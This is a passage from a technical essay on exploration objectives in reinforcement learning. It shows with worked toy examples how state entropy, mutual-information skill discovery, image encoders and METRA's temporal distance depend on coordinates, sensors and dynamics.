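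A further requirement, information monotonicity, concerns functions that relabel or merge states. Applying such a function must never lower the total reward, and must leave it unchanged if and only if the function loses no information. If the reward is f(1/p) and a function merges a group of states with total visits P and total size V, the merged state has density P/V. The reciprocal, V/P, is the average of 1/p over the visits to the group, so merging replaces the average of f(1/p) with f of the average of 1/p. By Jensen's inequality, this cannot lower the total if f is concave. If f is strictly concave, the total stays the same only when the visits were already spread evenly within the group. Nedergaard and Morales show that only strictly concave functions f meet this requirement.

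The logarithm gives state entropy, and the square root gives count-based exploration, an older method whose bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Both belong to a one-parameter family. Nedergaard and Morales single out this family because it gives an especially regular trade-off between exploring and collecting ordinary reward, though that result assumes that the agent can produce any distribution of visits. Unifying two methods derived from quite different principles is an achievement, but the density p still needs a base measure, the V in the proof, which is again the reference measure.

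In the two-room example, suppose each of the nine states (the empty room and the eight dial readings) has size 1. With f = log₂, a robot that divides its time equally between the rooms scores 2.5 bits, and the best share of time in the dial room is 8/9. Hiding the dial changes neither number, because the proof gives a merged state the combined size of its members, so the dial room has size 8. A designer who had never heard of the dial would give each room a size of 1, and the best split would again be even. The theorem does not cover this case, because the designer's V did not come from the nine-state list.

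Even when V is carried along, hiding detail can change the score. If the eight readings are unevenly distributed, with only 2 bits of entropy, the equal split scores 2.0 bits with the dial recorded and 2.5 with it hidden. Merging states can never raise Shannon entropy, but it raises this score because a room of size 8 is scored as if its readings were evenly distributed.

Changing from x to y loses no information on the corridor, so by the theorem the scores must be equal in both. They are equal if V remains the length measured in x, but if V becomes the length measured in y, the ranking reverses as before.

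For some of the permitted functions, changing the units of V can change how policies rank. A logarithm preserves the ranking because new units add the same constant to every policy's score, and a power such as the square root preserves it because they multiply every score by the same factor. With log(x + 1), new units can change the ranking, as happened with the nearest-neighbour reward of Seo and colleagues. Nedergaard and Morales count log(x + 1) among the functions that their theory justifies, and it does satisfy the theorem, provided that V keeps its original units.

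In practice, V is seldom carried over from one representation to another. Nearest-neighbour estimates measure the size of a region in the embedding space, so V depends on the encoder. Nedergaard and Morales recommend measuring occupancy in a transformed or smaller representation in many applications, but leave the choice of representation to future research. Their theorem therefore narrows down the shape of the reward without settling how much each state counts.

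They also apply monotonicity to agents that see only observations. Because an observation is a function of the state, the score computed from observations is an upper bound on the score computed from states. Raising this bound does not necessarily raise the score computed from states. Suppose the robot on the four-cell floor starts in A and has a camera that cannot distinguish A from C. It moves from A to B or D with equal probability, then always returns to A. With A and C merged into a state of size 2, its score is 2 bits, the maximum, although it never enters C. Its score computed from the unmerged states is 1.5 bits.

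### Taking the reference from the agent's own behaviour

Mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, needs no reference from the designer. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes it both as a relative entropy and as a difference of entropies:

I(X; Y) = D(P(X, Y) ‖ P(X)P(Y)) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The product P(X)P(Y) is the distribution X and Y would have if they were independent. It replaces m and follows from the behaviour of the agent and the environment.

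Two families of objectives rely on this quantity. Empowerment is the largest mutual information between an agent's next few actions and a later observation, over all ways of choosing the actions. Kiefer describes it as combining control over outcomes with variety among them, and connects it with keeping one's options open. From cell A, the robot can reach each of the four cells within two steps. If it always observes which cell it is in, its empowerment over two steps is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

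The other family is skill discovery, in which the agent draws a label Z, its skill, at the start of a run and then follows a policy that depends on that label. Training maximises I(S; Z), the information that the states give about the skill. In DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), the best-known method, a second neural network predicts the skill from the state, and the agent receives a higher reward when this network assigns a higher probability to the correct skill.

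The proof that coordinates don't matter is short. For states with a density,

I(S; Z) = E[log₂ (p(s | z) / p(s))]

Replacing s by y = g(s), with g invertible, divides both densities by |g′(s)|, so the factor cancels in their ratio. Renaming the skills only reorders the terms of the sum. The same argument applies to invertible changes of the actions and observations in empowerment.

Suppose an agent on the corridor has two equally likely skills, one that spreads its visits evenly over the left half and one that spreads them evenly over the right half. In x, the overall entropy is 0 bits and the entropy within each skill is −1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. In y, the overall entropy is 1.5 bits and the entropies within the two skills are −1 and 2 bits, which average 0.5, so the mutual information is again 1 bit, without anyone having to carry a reference from x to y.

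Mutual information also removes the effect of the random dial. Suppose the robot chooses the dial room with probability p. Including the dial in the observation raises H(Y) by 3p bits, but it also raises H(Y | X) by 3p bits, because knowing which room the robot chose doesn't help to predict the reading. The difference is H(p, 1 − p), which peaks at an equal split, as it would without the dial. The dial drops out because the robot has no influence over it, so the designer doesn't have to know that it is irrelevant. If the robot turns the dial by hand, however, it controls all eight outcomes, and empowerment counts them whether or not anything depends on the dial.

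### What invariance costs

If the two skills on the corridor shrink so that one covers positions 0.50 to 0.51 and the other covers 0.51 to 0.52, the agent visits only a fiftieth of the corridor. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because the state still identifies the skill without error. With N equally likely skills, the mutual information is at most log₂ N bits, and it reaches that maximum whenever no two skills share a state.

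This insensitivity to distance follows from the invariance. An invertible map can stretch two neighbouring centimetres to fill most of the corridor, so a measure that is unchanged by every such map cannot score long journeys higher than short ones.

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) blames this property for the poor coverage of many skill-discovery methods, which often end up with simple, static behaviours. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) does the same, citing the identity I(S; Z) = I(f(S); Z) for invertible f. The identity explains only why the objective fails to encourage wide coverage. Skills that divide the whole corridor between them score just as well as the tiny ones, so something else must lead the methods to favour the tiny ones.

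Part of the explanation is that small differences are easier to learn. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) gives the example of the simulated four-legged Ant, which can make its skills distinguishable by assigning each one a different set of joint angles. This is much easier than learning to walk in different directions. The way the agent learns also contributes. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) works out the reward on a small grid for two skills that both start in the centre, assuming perfect estimates of the visits so far. The reward is highest in states that only one of the skills has visited, and zero in states that neither has visited. The agent therefore loses reward when it moves into new states, even if those states would eventually make the skills just as easy to tell apart.

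Because I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z), an agent can raise it equally well by increasing the entropy of the states or by making each skill more concentrated. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* reports that methods which explicitly maximise the H(S) term produce more varied behaviour. If they estimate that term from distances between embeddings, however, the result again depends on the encoder. When Lee and colleagues split state marginal matching into several policies, they obtain a reward that resembles the one used in skill discovery, plus a novelty term for visiting states that the policy has rarely visited and a term for the target p*. They suspect that earlier skill-discovery methods failed on complex tasks because they lacked the novelty term. Restoring it brings back both coverage and the need for a target. Park and colleagues instead replace relative entropy with a measure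 that depends on distance, and base that distance on the number of time steps between states.

The invariance can also fail for maps that merge states. For any function f, I(f(S); Z) is at most I(S; Z), and it can be much smaller. If one skill waits in cell A and another waits in C, the states carry 1 bit about the skill, but images from a camera that cannot distinguish the two cells carry none. The objective then gives an agent trained on those images no incentive to learn both skills. The same camera reduces the robot's two-step empowerment from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, although the robot can still reach all four cells.

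With continuous outcomes, the sensor's resolution acts as the reference measure. A robot that could choose and observe its position in the corridor exactly would have infinite empowerment. Its empowerment is finite only if the sensor, or the robot's control over its movement, is imprecise. If control is exact but the sensor reports only which of eight equal cells the robot is in, the empowerment is 3 bits, and to attain it the robot must choose half of its destinations in the right half of the corridor. If the sensor instead reports the left half as a single cell and divides the right half into eight, the empowerment rises to log₂ 9 bits, and 8/9 of the destinations must lie on the right, the same share as for the agent that maximised entropy in y.

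## What does an agent cover when it sees images?

A robot that spreads its visits evenly over camera images can neglect places that look alike, and it can collect new images without going anywhere. Most agents that learn from images first pass them through an encoder, which changes the measured difference between two images.

### Look-alike states and sensor noise

Let S be the state and X the observation. The entropy of the pair can again be computed in two ways, as in the proof about merged states, except that a noisy sensor can now deliver different observations in the same state:

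H(S) + H(X | S) = H(S, X) = H(X) + H(S | X)

Rearranging gives the difference between state entropy and observation entropy:

H(S) − H(X) = H(S | X) − H(X | S)

H(S | X) is the average uncertainty about the state after seeing the picture. It is positive when several visited states look alike, and observation entropy does not count this variety of states. H(X | S) is the average variety of pictures that a single state produces, for example through flicker or sensor noise. Observation entropy includes it, although the robot has not reached any new state.

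On the four-cell floor, the cycler has a state entropy of 2 bits. With a camera that cannot distinguish A from C, its observation entropy is 1.5 bits. Adding a lamp in B that switches at every step to one of four equally likely colours raises the observation entropy by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, to 2 bits. The state entropy is still 2 bits, because the colour doesn't help to predict what happens next and can be left out of the state.

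The two numbers agree only because the errors happen to cancel. A robot that maximises observation entropy sees each of six pictures equally often: four in B, one in D, and one that A and C share. It therefore spends two thirds of its time in B. If it starts in A, it can do this without ever entering C. Its observation entropy is then 2.58 bits, but its state entropy is only 1.25 bits.

Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, studied how much state entropy an agent achieves by maximising observation entropy. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an environment in which the agent receives observations instead of states.) They prove that

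H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X | S)

This also follows from the identity above, because H(S | X) cannot be negative. An agent with high observation entropy and little noise must therefore visit many states. The bound does not measure how much variety the agent overlooks. If the camera shows the same picture everywhere, the bound guarantees only that the state entropy is at least zero.

Zamboni and colleagues also give an upper limit on H(S) − H(X), but it does not hold in general. The limit is the logarithm of the largest singular value of the observation matrix, which has a row for each state and a column for each observation. Suppose an agent divides its time equally among four states that all produce the same observation. The matrix is a column of four ones, whose largest singular value is 2, so the limit is 1 bit, but the actual gap is 2 bits. The last step of the proof lets the share of the most-visited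 state approach 1, which excludes the policies that spread their visits.

An obvious remedy for noise is to maximise H(X) − H(X | S). The agent can't compute the second term, because it depends on how much time the agent spends in each hidden state. Zamboni and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows the observation matrix, perhaps from the camera's specifications, and they subtract a penalty for each observation, scaled by a weight between 0 and 1. They compute the penalty by applying the entropy formula to the observation's column of the matrix, so it is largest for observations that many states can produce. Their theoretical guarantee for this objective relies on the faulty upper limit, so the support for the objective comes from experiments.

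Those experiments used small gridworlds, with 16 training runs per method. The ideal was an agent with access to the true states. When the observations contained little noise, maximising observation entropy gave nearly as much state entropy as the ideal. With noisier observations in the same grid, the agents still achieved high observation entropy, but their state entropy was well below the ideal, with or without the penalty. In the last test, one block of the observation matrix was almost random and another was nearly deterministic. The penalty narrowed the gap in this test by sending the agent more often to places with reliable observations. That helps if the agent was spending too much time in noisy areas, but unreliable observations don't make a place less worth visiting.

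### The noisy television

Researchers often illustrate the noise problem with a television. Suppose a robot can divide its time as it likes among 17 cells. Sixteen of them each show a different, unchanging picture. In the last cell, a television shows one of 256 other pictures at every step, all equally likely. There are 272 pictures in total, so by the rule for optimal shares, a robot that maximises observation entropy spends 256/272 of its time, or 94%, at the television.

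| Policy | Time at the television | State entropy | Observation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the 16 plain cells | 0% | 4.00 bits | 4.00 bits |
| Even over all 17 cells | 6% | 4.09 bits | 4.56 bits |
| Maximum observation entropy | 94% | 0.56 bits | 8.09 bits |
| Never leaves the television | 100% | 0 bits | 8.00 bits |

A robot that never leaves the television gets 99% of the maximum observation entropy. Visiting the other sixteen cells adds at most 0.09 bits, so the objective gives a learning algorithm very little reward for finding them.

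Subtracting H(X | S) in full would solve this. Each picture identifies its cell, so H(X) − H(X | S) equals the state entropy, and the best policy is again the even one. The penalty that Zamboni and colleagues use instead would change little, because it works against pictures that many states share, and each television picture can come from only one cell. The picture has a probability of 1/256 there, so its column contributes a penalty of at most 8/256, or 0.03 bits.

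In the example, two pictures count as different unless they match exactly. With a real camera, even two pictures of the same plain cell would rarely match, so agents that learn from images measure the distance between pictures instead. Whether the television attracts them then depends on how far apart the encoder places the television's pictures.

### Estimating entropy from distances

Suppose an agent has stored N visits as points in an embedding with q dimensions, and let dᵢ be the distance from visit i to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius dᵢ around the visit contains about k of the N visits, and its volume is c dᵢ^q, where c depends only on q. The density there is about k / (N c dᵢ^q). Averaging minus the logarithm of this density over all visits gives the entropy estimate H ≈ (q/N) Σ log₂ dᵢ + constant, which is high when the neighbours are far away. Stretching one dimension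 can change which visits are neighbours. For example, suppose three images have embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (1, 0), at distance 1. If the encoder triples its first output, that point moves to (3, 0), and the nearest neighbour is now (0, 2), at distance 2. If the stretch is large enough, differences in the other dimensions hardly affect the distances, and the agent gets almost no reward for producing them.

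Designers face this problem whenever they combine different kinds of features. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) combine the state with an estimate of future reward and warn that typical distances in the two can differ greatly. *ELEMENT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent two entropy rewards, one for variety within a run and one for variety over its whole history. For simulated robots, it computes both from five random features joined to the robot's position and torso orientation. The size of the random features therefore partly determines how much a metre of travel counts.

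### Which pictures each encoder places far apart

With raw pixels, the usual distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels. A faint change over a large area can therefore produce a larger distance than a movement of the robot. In an image of 84 × 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, brightening 6,000 background pixels by 0.1 gives a distance of 7.7, while a leg movement that changes 200 pixels by 0.5 gives only 7.1. Seo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by randomly changing the background colour in images of a simulated robot. An image's nearest neighbours in pixel space all had similar backgrounds.

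RE3 (Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration) uses a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. The network's weights are random and never change. In the main robot experiments, four layers of filters feed a final layer that outputs 50 numbers. Even without training, images with similar shapes in similar places tend to get similar embeddings. In the test with changing backgrounds, the averaged features of several random encoders picked out neighbours with similar joint positions but different colours. However, a random encoder has no information about which parts of the image the agent can influence. If the television's pictures differ in shape as well as colour, the encoder can still place them far apart.

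APT, the method from *Behavior From the Void*, originally used contrastive learning. The designer alters each image in ways that should not matter, such as shifting or cropping it slightly. Training then pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same image and pushes apart the embeddings of different images. The television's 256 pictures are different images, so training pushes their embeddings apart too.

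The choice of alterations also matters. Seo and colleagues found that contrastive features worked poorly in MiniGrid, a collection of small mazes where the agent receives a 7 × 7 map of symbols instead of a camera image. Shifting such a map by one cell changes where the door is, whereas a photograph keeps its content when shifted by a few pixels.

The 2020 method Never Give Up learns its features by inverse dynamics, which means training a network to predict the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The pictures on a television that the agent cannot influence don't help predict the action, so training does not push the encoder to represent them. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of training to learn a predictive model, describes the training as anchoring the embedding to "controllable structure".

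However, predicting actions may require very little information about the state. Suppose a robot in a corridor of 99 cells can step left, step right or wait. An encoder that outputs only the cell's number modulo 3 keeps enough information to identify every action, except steps into an end wall, which no encoder could distinguish from waiting. But it merges the 99 cells into three groups, which lowers the maximum entropy from 6.63 bits to 1.58. A trained encoder may well keep more information, but its training objective doesn't require it to.

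Even if the features capture everything the agent controls, the agent may spend its time on the parts that are easiest to vary. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm from images on tasks such as opening a door. They added a state-entropy bonus to the task reward, using features from a curiosity method that also trains on inverse dynamics. The bonus generally didn't speed up learning, and it slowed learning in several tasks. They explain that moving the arm in any direction leads to novel states, while the tasks depend on small objects.

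ImageNet features come from a network trained to sort photographs into categories. This task requires distinguishing a dog from a lorry, but not distinguishing two postures of the same dog. Two postures of a simulated robot may therefore have similar embeddings, even though the difference between them is crucial for learning to walk. A network trained on captions would learn different distinctions.

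### Why a random encoder did better in 2021

Seo and colleagues compared random, contrastive, inverse-dynamics and ImageNet encoders on simulated robots that learned to move from camera images. Every agent used the same learning algorithm and received the task reward plus a bonus based on nearest-neighbour distance. The contrastive and inverse-dynamics encoders were separate from the network that chose the actions, so good features could help only through the bonus. Over five runs per method, agents with the random encoder learned the tasks in fewer steps than those with any of the other three.

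They attribute the advantage over contrastive and inverse-dynamics features to stability. A fixed encoder keeps the distance between any two images constant, whereas an encoder that keeps learning changes the distances even if the agent repeats its behaviour exactly. Li and colleagues use a fixed encoder for the same reason, because if the encoder drifts, the agent can reach apparently new states "without meaningful actions". For example, suppose an agent stands still while its encoder moves the embedding of the current view from 0 to 0.5. If the memory contains only embeddings from before the change, the view looks new.

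The ImageNet encoder was also fixed, so stability can't explain its result. Seo and colleagues suggest that its features weren't useful because photographs look too different from simulated robots. Both explanations are plausible, but the contrastive and inverse-dynamics encoders changed during training and also kept different details from the random encoder, so the slower learning with them doesn't show how much of the difference was due to drift.

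The bonus in these experiments was the distance itself rather than its logarithm, so it rewarded a large average distance and was not quite an entropy estimate. Seo and colleagues report similar results with the logarithm. They also divided the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation, so that producing larger numbers could not by itself give an encoder an advantage.

Faster learning of a task is only indirect evidence of coverage. For a more direct test, Seo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, for 500,000 steps without a task reward and estimated the entropy of its body readings, which the agent never received. The random encoder led to higher entropy than contrastive or inverse-dynamics features. This shows that an agent can spread its visits over body states while seeing only images. However, the test used a single robot with three runs per method,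 and the entropy estimate depends on how the designer scales angles and velocities.

The random encoder also needs no training, while the inverse-dynamics version required about twice as much computation on one Hopper task. Three standard ways of drawing the random weights gave similar results on that task. The size of the encoder's output mattered more in Atari games, where 50 numbers were enough for most games but 150 worked better for Montezuma's Revenge. Seo and colleagues still expect that fixed pretrained features could be more useful in visually complex environments.

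### What later comparisons add

We can no longer identify an exploration method's encoder from its name. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) rebuilt RE3, APT and a related method, Proto-RL, on the features of the agent's policy. Its version of RE3 applies a fixed random encoder to those features instead of to pixels, so the distances between the same images can change if the features change as the policy learns. Its version of APT learns by predicting the next embedding and the action instead of by contrastive learning. Its version of Proto-RL, which sorts embeddings into learned clusters, keeps old embeddings in memory after the encoder has changed, so it risks the drift that Li and colleagues warn about.

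Random encoders are still in use. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses RE3's random encoder to find the edge of the region an agent has explored. When Park and Lee replaced RE3's novelty measure with the prediction error of another network, their method still worked, but slightly less well. An agent trained with RE3 alone failed to learn one of their tasks, in which a simulated walker was rewarded only for getting far from its starting point.

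No encoder has performed best in every environment. In experiments by Li and colleagues, which measured entropy within a run, RE3 did better than RISE, which uses learned autoencoder features, on Hopper (4.60 against 3.94) and in the video game Mario (7.24 against 6.50). RISE did better on the four-legged Ant (5.01 against 4.38) and on a simulated humanoid (4.69 against 3.22). RISE also uses a different definition of entropy, so the encoder may not explain all of the difference.

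Li and colleagues trained the encoder for their own Mario agent in advance, on frames from a player acting at random, and then kept it fixed. A fixed encoder avoids drift, but this one was trained only on what a random player encounters. They acknowledge that a suitable encoder is hard to obtain in environments where reaching new places takes many steps.

A comparison of 24 objectives by Keller and colleagues suggests that coverage is less useful with images than with body readings. They let each agent explore without a task, then tested how well the model it had learned supported new tasks. With body readings from simulated robots, many methods matched an agent trained on the tasks themselves. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agent saw as images, the best method reached only 51% of the performance of an agent trained on the tasks. Many of the entropy methods that had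 beaten random exploration on the robots brought no benefit in Craftax. Besides its images, the game differs from the robot tasks in having discrete actions and achievements that build on one another.

Keller and colleagues also tested a simulated walker with images and with body readings, and found that the best way to learn features depended on the input. Entropy and curiosity methods worked particularly well from images when the model learned to reconstruct its observations. A model that learned without reconstruction could also transfer well to new tasks when it received body readings.

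Studies of robot control, which measure task success rather than coverage, show similar variation. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), agents with fixed features from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, succeeded in 72% of trials after a first change in the appearance of a simulated house. Agents with features from two other pretrained encoders, I-JEPA and MAE, succeeded in at most 47% and 35%, respectively. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), pretraining raised the average success rate of one network design from 78.1% to 97.0% but lowered that of another, a smaller relative of the ImageNet encoder in the RE3 comparison, from 82.1% to 74.5%. The poor result with ImageNet features in 2021 therefore does not show that pretraining in general works poorly.

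### Random variation or an informative test

A better encoder could make the television uninteresting, but the agent might still prefer random variation to learning something. Viteri and colleagues distinguish these preferences with an imaginary machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off a display. Play keeps the display on but does not reveal the answer. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

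The display shows a digit and a colour. The agent's buttons set the digit, and a fair coin toss decides the colour. The agent knows these rules from the start, so it can learn nothing from the display, however much the output varies.

Viteri and colleagues calculated which policies get the most reward under several objectives. With a count-based bonus for observations, every optimal policy skips the inspection in runs of at least 64 steps. Rewards for surprising observations have the same result when later rewards are discounted, and so does empowerment, because the buttons control the digit. With the same discounting, a reward for information about the alarm favours inspection.

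An agent that plays instead of inspecting loses information it cannot recover. It can wait for any finite time without hearing the alarm and still not know whether it will ring later, so in the worst case it can only guess what inspection would have revealed. An agent that inspects misses no evidence, because it can imitate the display by tossing a coin.

State-visitation entropy fails in a similar way in the three-state environment mentioned earlier, even though the agent sees its state exactly. The agent moves once from a starting state to state 0 or state 1 and stays there. The action TEST leads to the state whose number matches a hidden bit. The other action, RANDOM, leads to either state with equal probability and reveals nothing about the bit.

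Suppose the agent chooses TEST with probability p. With discount factor γ, the starting state has a visit share of 1 − γ. The state that TEST leads to has a share of γ(1 + p)/2, and the remaining state has γ(1 − p)/2. If h(u) is the entropy of a split into shares u and 1 − u, the total is

H = h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2)

This is highest when p = 0, so the agent never runs the test. With γ = 0.9, always choosing RANDOM gives 1.37 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for always choosing TEST.

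TEST scores badly because the hidden bit is fixed, so the test always leads to the same state. To someone who considers both values of the bit equally likely, TEST and RANDOM are equally unpredictable, and both would have the same entropy if it were computed from that person's forecast. Viteri and colleagues instead compute entropy separately for each value of the bit and judge a policy by the lower result, though in this example both values give the same score.

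A better camera or encoder would not change this outcome, because the extra entropy comes from RANDOM taking the agent to different states on different runs, not from sensor noise. The result applies to a policy that already maximises the objective and runs once. An agent that learns by trial and error might try TEST during training and record what it finds, but it would still have no reason under the objective to choose TEST afterwards.

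## Can the environment's dynamics decide which states are far apart?

The environment's dynamics can partly determine which states are far apart. The number of time steps an agent needs to get from one state to another does not depend on the designer's choice of coordinates or on how similar the states look on camera. Measuring coverage by this temporal distance therefore removes the distortions caused by stretched coordinates and most of those caused by sensor noise. But the number of steps still depends on the actions and the time step the designer chooses, and a change that takes many steps isn't necessarily important.

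### Entropy with degrees of similarity

Shannon entropy treats any two states as either the same or different. Guo and colleagues let two states be partly the same, with a similarity k that runs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). For a distribution of visits p, let p_k(x) be the average similarity between x and a state drawn at random from the visits. The geometry-aware entropy is

H_k(p) = −E[log₂ p_k(x)]

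If k is 1 for identical states and 0 for every other pair, p_k(x) equals p(x) and the formula gives ordinary Shannon entropy.

Suppose an agent can divide its time as it likes among three states. States A and B have similarity s, and C is completely different from both. Let q be the share of time in C, with the rest split evenly between A and B. Then p_k is q in state C and (1 − q)(1 + s)/2 in each of the other two, so

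H_k = h(q) + (1 − q) log₂ [2/(1 + s)]

where h(q) is the entropy of a split into q and 1 − q. By the rule for groups of states, A and B together count as 2/(1 + s) states and C counts as one, so the best share for C is

q = (1 + s)/(3 + s)

With s = 0, A, B and C count as three states, and C gets 1/3 of the time. With s = 0.8, A and B together count as 1.11 states, and C gets 0.47 of the time. With s = 1, A and B count as one state, and C gets 1/2 of the time. A designer who isn't sure whether to merge two states can therefore merge them partly, but someone still has to supply s.

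The entropy objective can't determine which states are far apart. When Guo and colleagues learned a similarity only by raising the entropy, it flattened a two-peaked distribution into a uniform one, so they added a requirement based on time.

Geometric Entropy Maximisation (GEM) computes the similarity of two states x and x′ as k = exp(−c‖f(x) − f(x′)‖), where f is an embedding, and penalises the distance between the embeddings of consecutive states. The entropy term pushes embeddings apart, while the penalty keeps those of consecutive states close. States one step apart therefore end up closest, states two steps apart come next, and so on.

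They tested the penalty in a small two-room world that the agent saw as images. In the noisy version, one square changed at every step to a random colour from a set of 65,536. With the penalty, the agent did as well as it did without noise. When they removed the penalty, it did no better than a random policy. Any colour can follow any other in a single step, so an embedding that represented the colour would incur a large penalty at nearly every step. The television in the earlier example is also harmless because its 256 pictures are all one step apart.

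The dynamics do not fix the constant c, which determines how many steps apart two states must be to count as different. If A and B are one step apart and C is fifty steps away, c = 0.22 gives s = 0.8 and a best share of 0.47 for C, while c = 2 gives s = 0.14 and a best share of 0.36. Guo and colleagues varied the resolution of the embedding in the two rooms. At the finest setting, the agent spread its visits almost evenly within each room. At a medium setting, it kept to the walls, because cells in the middle of a room resembled one another while opposite walls still counted as different. At the coarsest setting, the embedding shrank to a line, and the agent had no incentive to leave a single path.

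### How METRA turns time steps into distance

METRA, the skill-discovery method of Park and colleagues, bases its objective on temporal distance. Each skill is a vector z. Instead of mutual information, METRA uses the Wasserstein distance between the actual joint distribution of states and skills and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

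On the corridor, mutual information was 1 bit both for two skills that cover one half each and for two skills that cover neighbouring centimetres. The Wasserstein distance measures how far a given skill's visits would have to move, on average, to match the agent's overall visits. This distance is 0.25 corridor lengths for the halves and 0.005 for the centimetres, so the wide skills score fifty times higher.

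A Wasserstein distance is hard to compute directly, so METRA derives a usable reward from its dual form. In that form, the distance is the largest gap in average score that any function f(s, z) can produce between the two distributions, provided the score never changes by more than the distance between its inputs. METRA restricts f to the form φ(s)·z, where φ is an encoder with as many outputs as z has components, and uses only the final state of a run, s_T. It draws skills with an average of zero, so the term for independent states and skills vanishes, leaving the average of φ(s_T)·z.

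The starting state doesn't depend on the skill, so subtracting φ(s₀)·z changes nothing on average. The difference φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) is the sum of the changes at each step, which gives the reward for a step from s to s′:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

An agent with skill z earns reward for moving through the embedding in the direction of z.

Without a limit, the encoder could raise every reward by multiplying its outputs. The limit is that ‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖ may not exceed the temporal distance from u to v, for any pair of states. Nobody has to calculate those distances. Park and colleagues prove that it is enough to require

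‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1

for states one step apart. If v is k steps from u, the shortest path has k links, each at most 1 long in the embedding, so the straight line between the ends is at most k. Recorded pairs of consecutive observations supply the links. Training then alternates between adjusting φ to raise the rewards within this limit and training the policy to collect them.

Because φ has only a few outputs, it can't represent every difference between states. Park and colleagues relate the differences it keeps to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data are most spread out. They prove the connection for a simplified case with a squared version of the objective, a linear encoder, and states that fill an ellipsoid in a space where straight-line distance equals temporal distance. The best encoder then keeps the ellipsoid's longest axes. For example, if a robot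 needs 100 steps to cross a hall lengthways, 40 to cross it sideways and 6 to raise its arm, an encoder with two outputs keeps the two floor directions and drops the arm's position.

In the experiments, two-number embeddings recovered floor position, both for the four-legged Ant, which received body readings, and for a simulated humanoid that received only images. Agents with larger skill spaces learned more varied behaviour. The designer therefore chooses how many axes the agent covers, in an order determined by the dynamics.

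Park and colleagues argue that temporal distance depends only on the environment's transitions and is "invariant to the state representation". This holds on the corridor, where a robot that covers a hundredth of the length per step needs 50 steps to cross the right half, whether the designer records x or the coordinate y that stretches that half eightfold. Unlike mutual information, METRA's objective can be both invariant to the representation and sensitive to distance, because it uses information about which states can follow which, and coordinates alone don't contain that information.

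### What the number of steps depends on

Designers choose a robot's actions, and the choice can distort distance just as a change of coordinates does. If the corridor has 100 cells and the robot moves one cell per step, each half is 49 steps from end to end. Adding an action that jumps ten cells but works only on the smoother floor of the right half cuts the distance there to 13 steps (four jumps and nine single moves). The left half then counts as almost four times as long as the right. The robot's body largely determines its motor commands, but many robots instead take commands such as "walk forward", and whoever writes the command set decides what a single step can achieve.

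Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, stress that the distance counts decisions and not physical time. If actions took different lengths of time, one would have to replace the count with their durations. Even with a fixed time step, its length matters. Suppose flipping a switch takes 0.1 seconds and walking through a doorway takes 0.9. An agent that decides once a second needs one step for either. An agent that decides every tenth of a second needs one step for the switch and nine for the doorway. (In its image-based walking tasks, METRA repeats each action for two simulator steps. That roughly halves all distances alike, which is as harmless as a change of units.)

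Steccanella and colleagues count a state as reachable if its probability is above zero. Their distance is therefore robust to noise, because changing the probabilities doesn't affect it as long as the same transitions remain possible. But it also places winning a one-in-a-million lottery a single step away from holding a ticket. Using the expected number of steps instead would place the win a million draws away, but that number depends on the policy.

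Temporal distance also depends on which states can be distinguished from observations. In METRA's image-based tasks, the floor has a colour gradient so that the agent can infer its location from the image. On a plain floor, images from two distant places could be identical, and the encoder would have to give them the same embedding no matter how long it takes to walk between them. Treating identical-looking states as one can also create false shortcuts. If two rooms at opposite ends of a building look the same, every room next to one of them appears to be next to the other.

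Repetitive movement shows the same dependence. Over a whole run, METRA's rewards add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, so a movement that ends with the readings it began with earns nothing in total. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* that steady walking therefore earns no net reward when a robot's readings are relative to its own body, because each stride returns them to their starting values. If the designer adds the robot's two floor coordinates to the readings, the same walk becomes one of the most highly rewarded behaviours.

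Adding position can make a skill's behavior depend on where the agent starts. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested METRA agents that had always started at the same point by starting them somewhere else. The same skill then produced different paths, because the policy had come to rely on absolute position. Their method, GenDa, keeps METRA's one-step limit and lets φ use position, but it gives the policy a separate embedding, which training encourages to leave out whatever φ already contains.

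### A slow dial and a broken vase

Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a hall that takes 100 steps to cross. A dial beside it has 1,000 positions, and the robot can turn it by one position per step. The dial starts near its middle setting, and nothing in the environment depends on it. In a run of 200 steps, the robot can move 50 steps towards either end of the hall, but it can turn the dial by 200 positions in either direction. If METRA's encoder has a single output, tracking the dial allows a total reward of 200 and tracking the robot's position allows only 50, so the agent learns to turn the dial.

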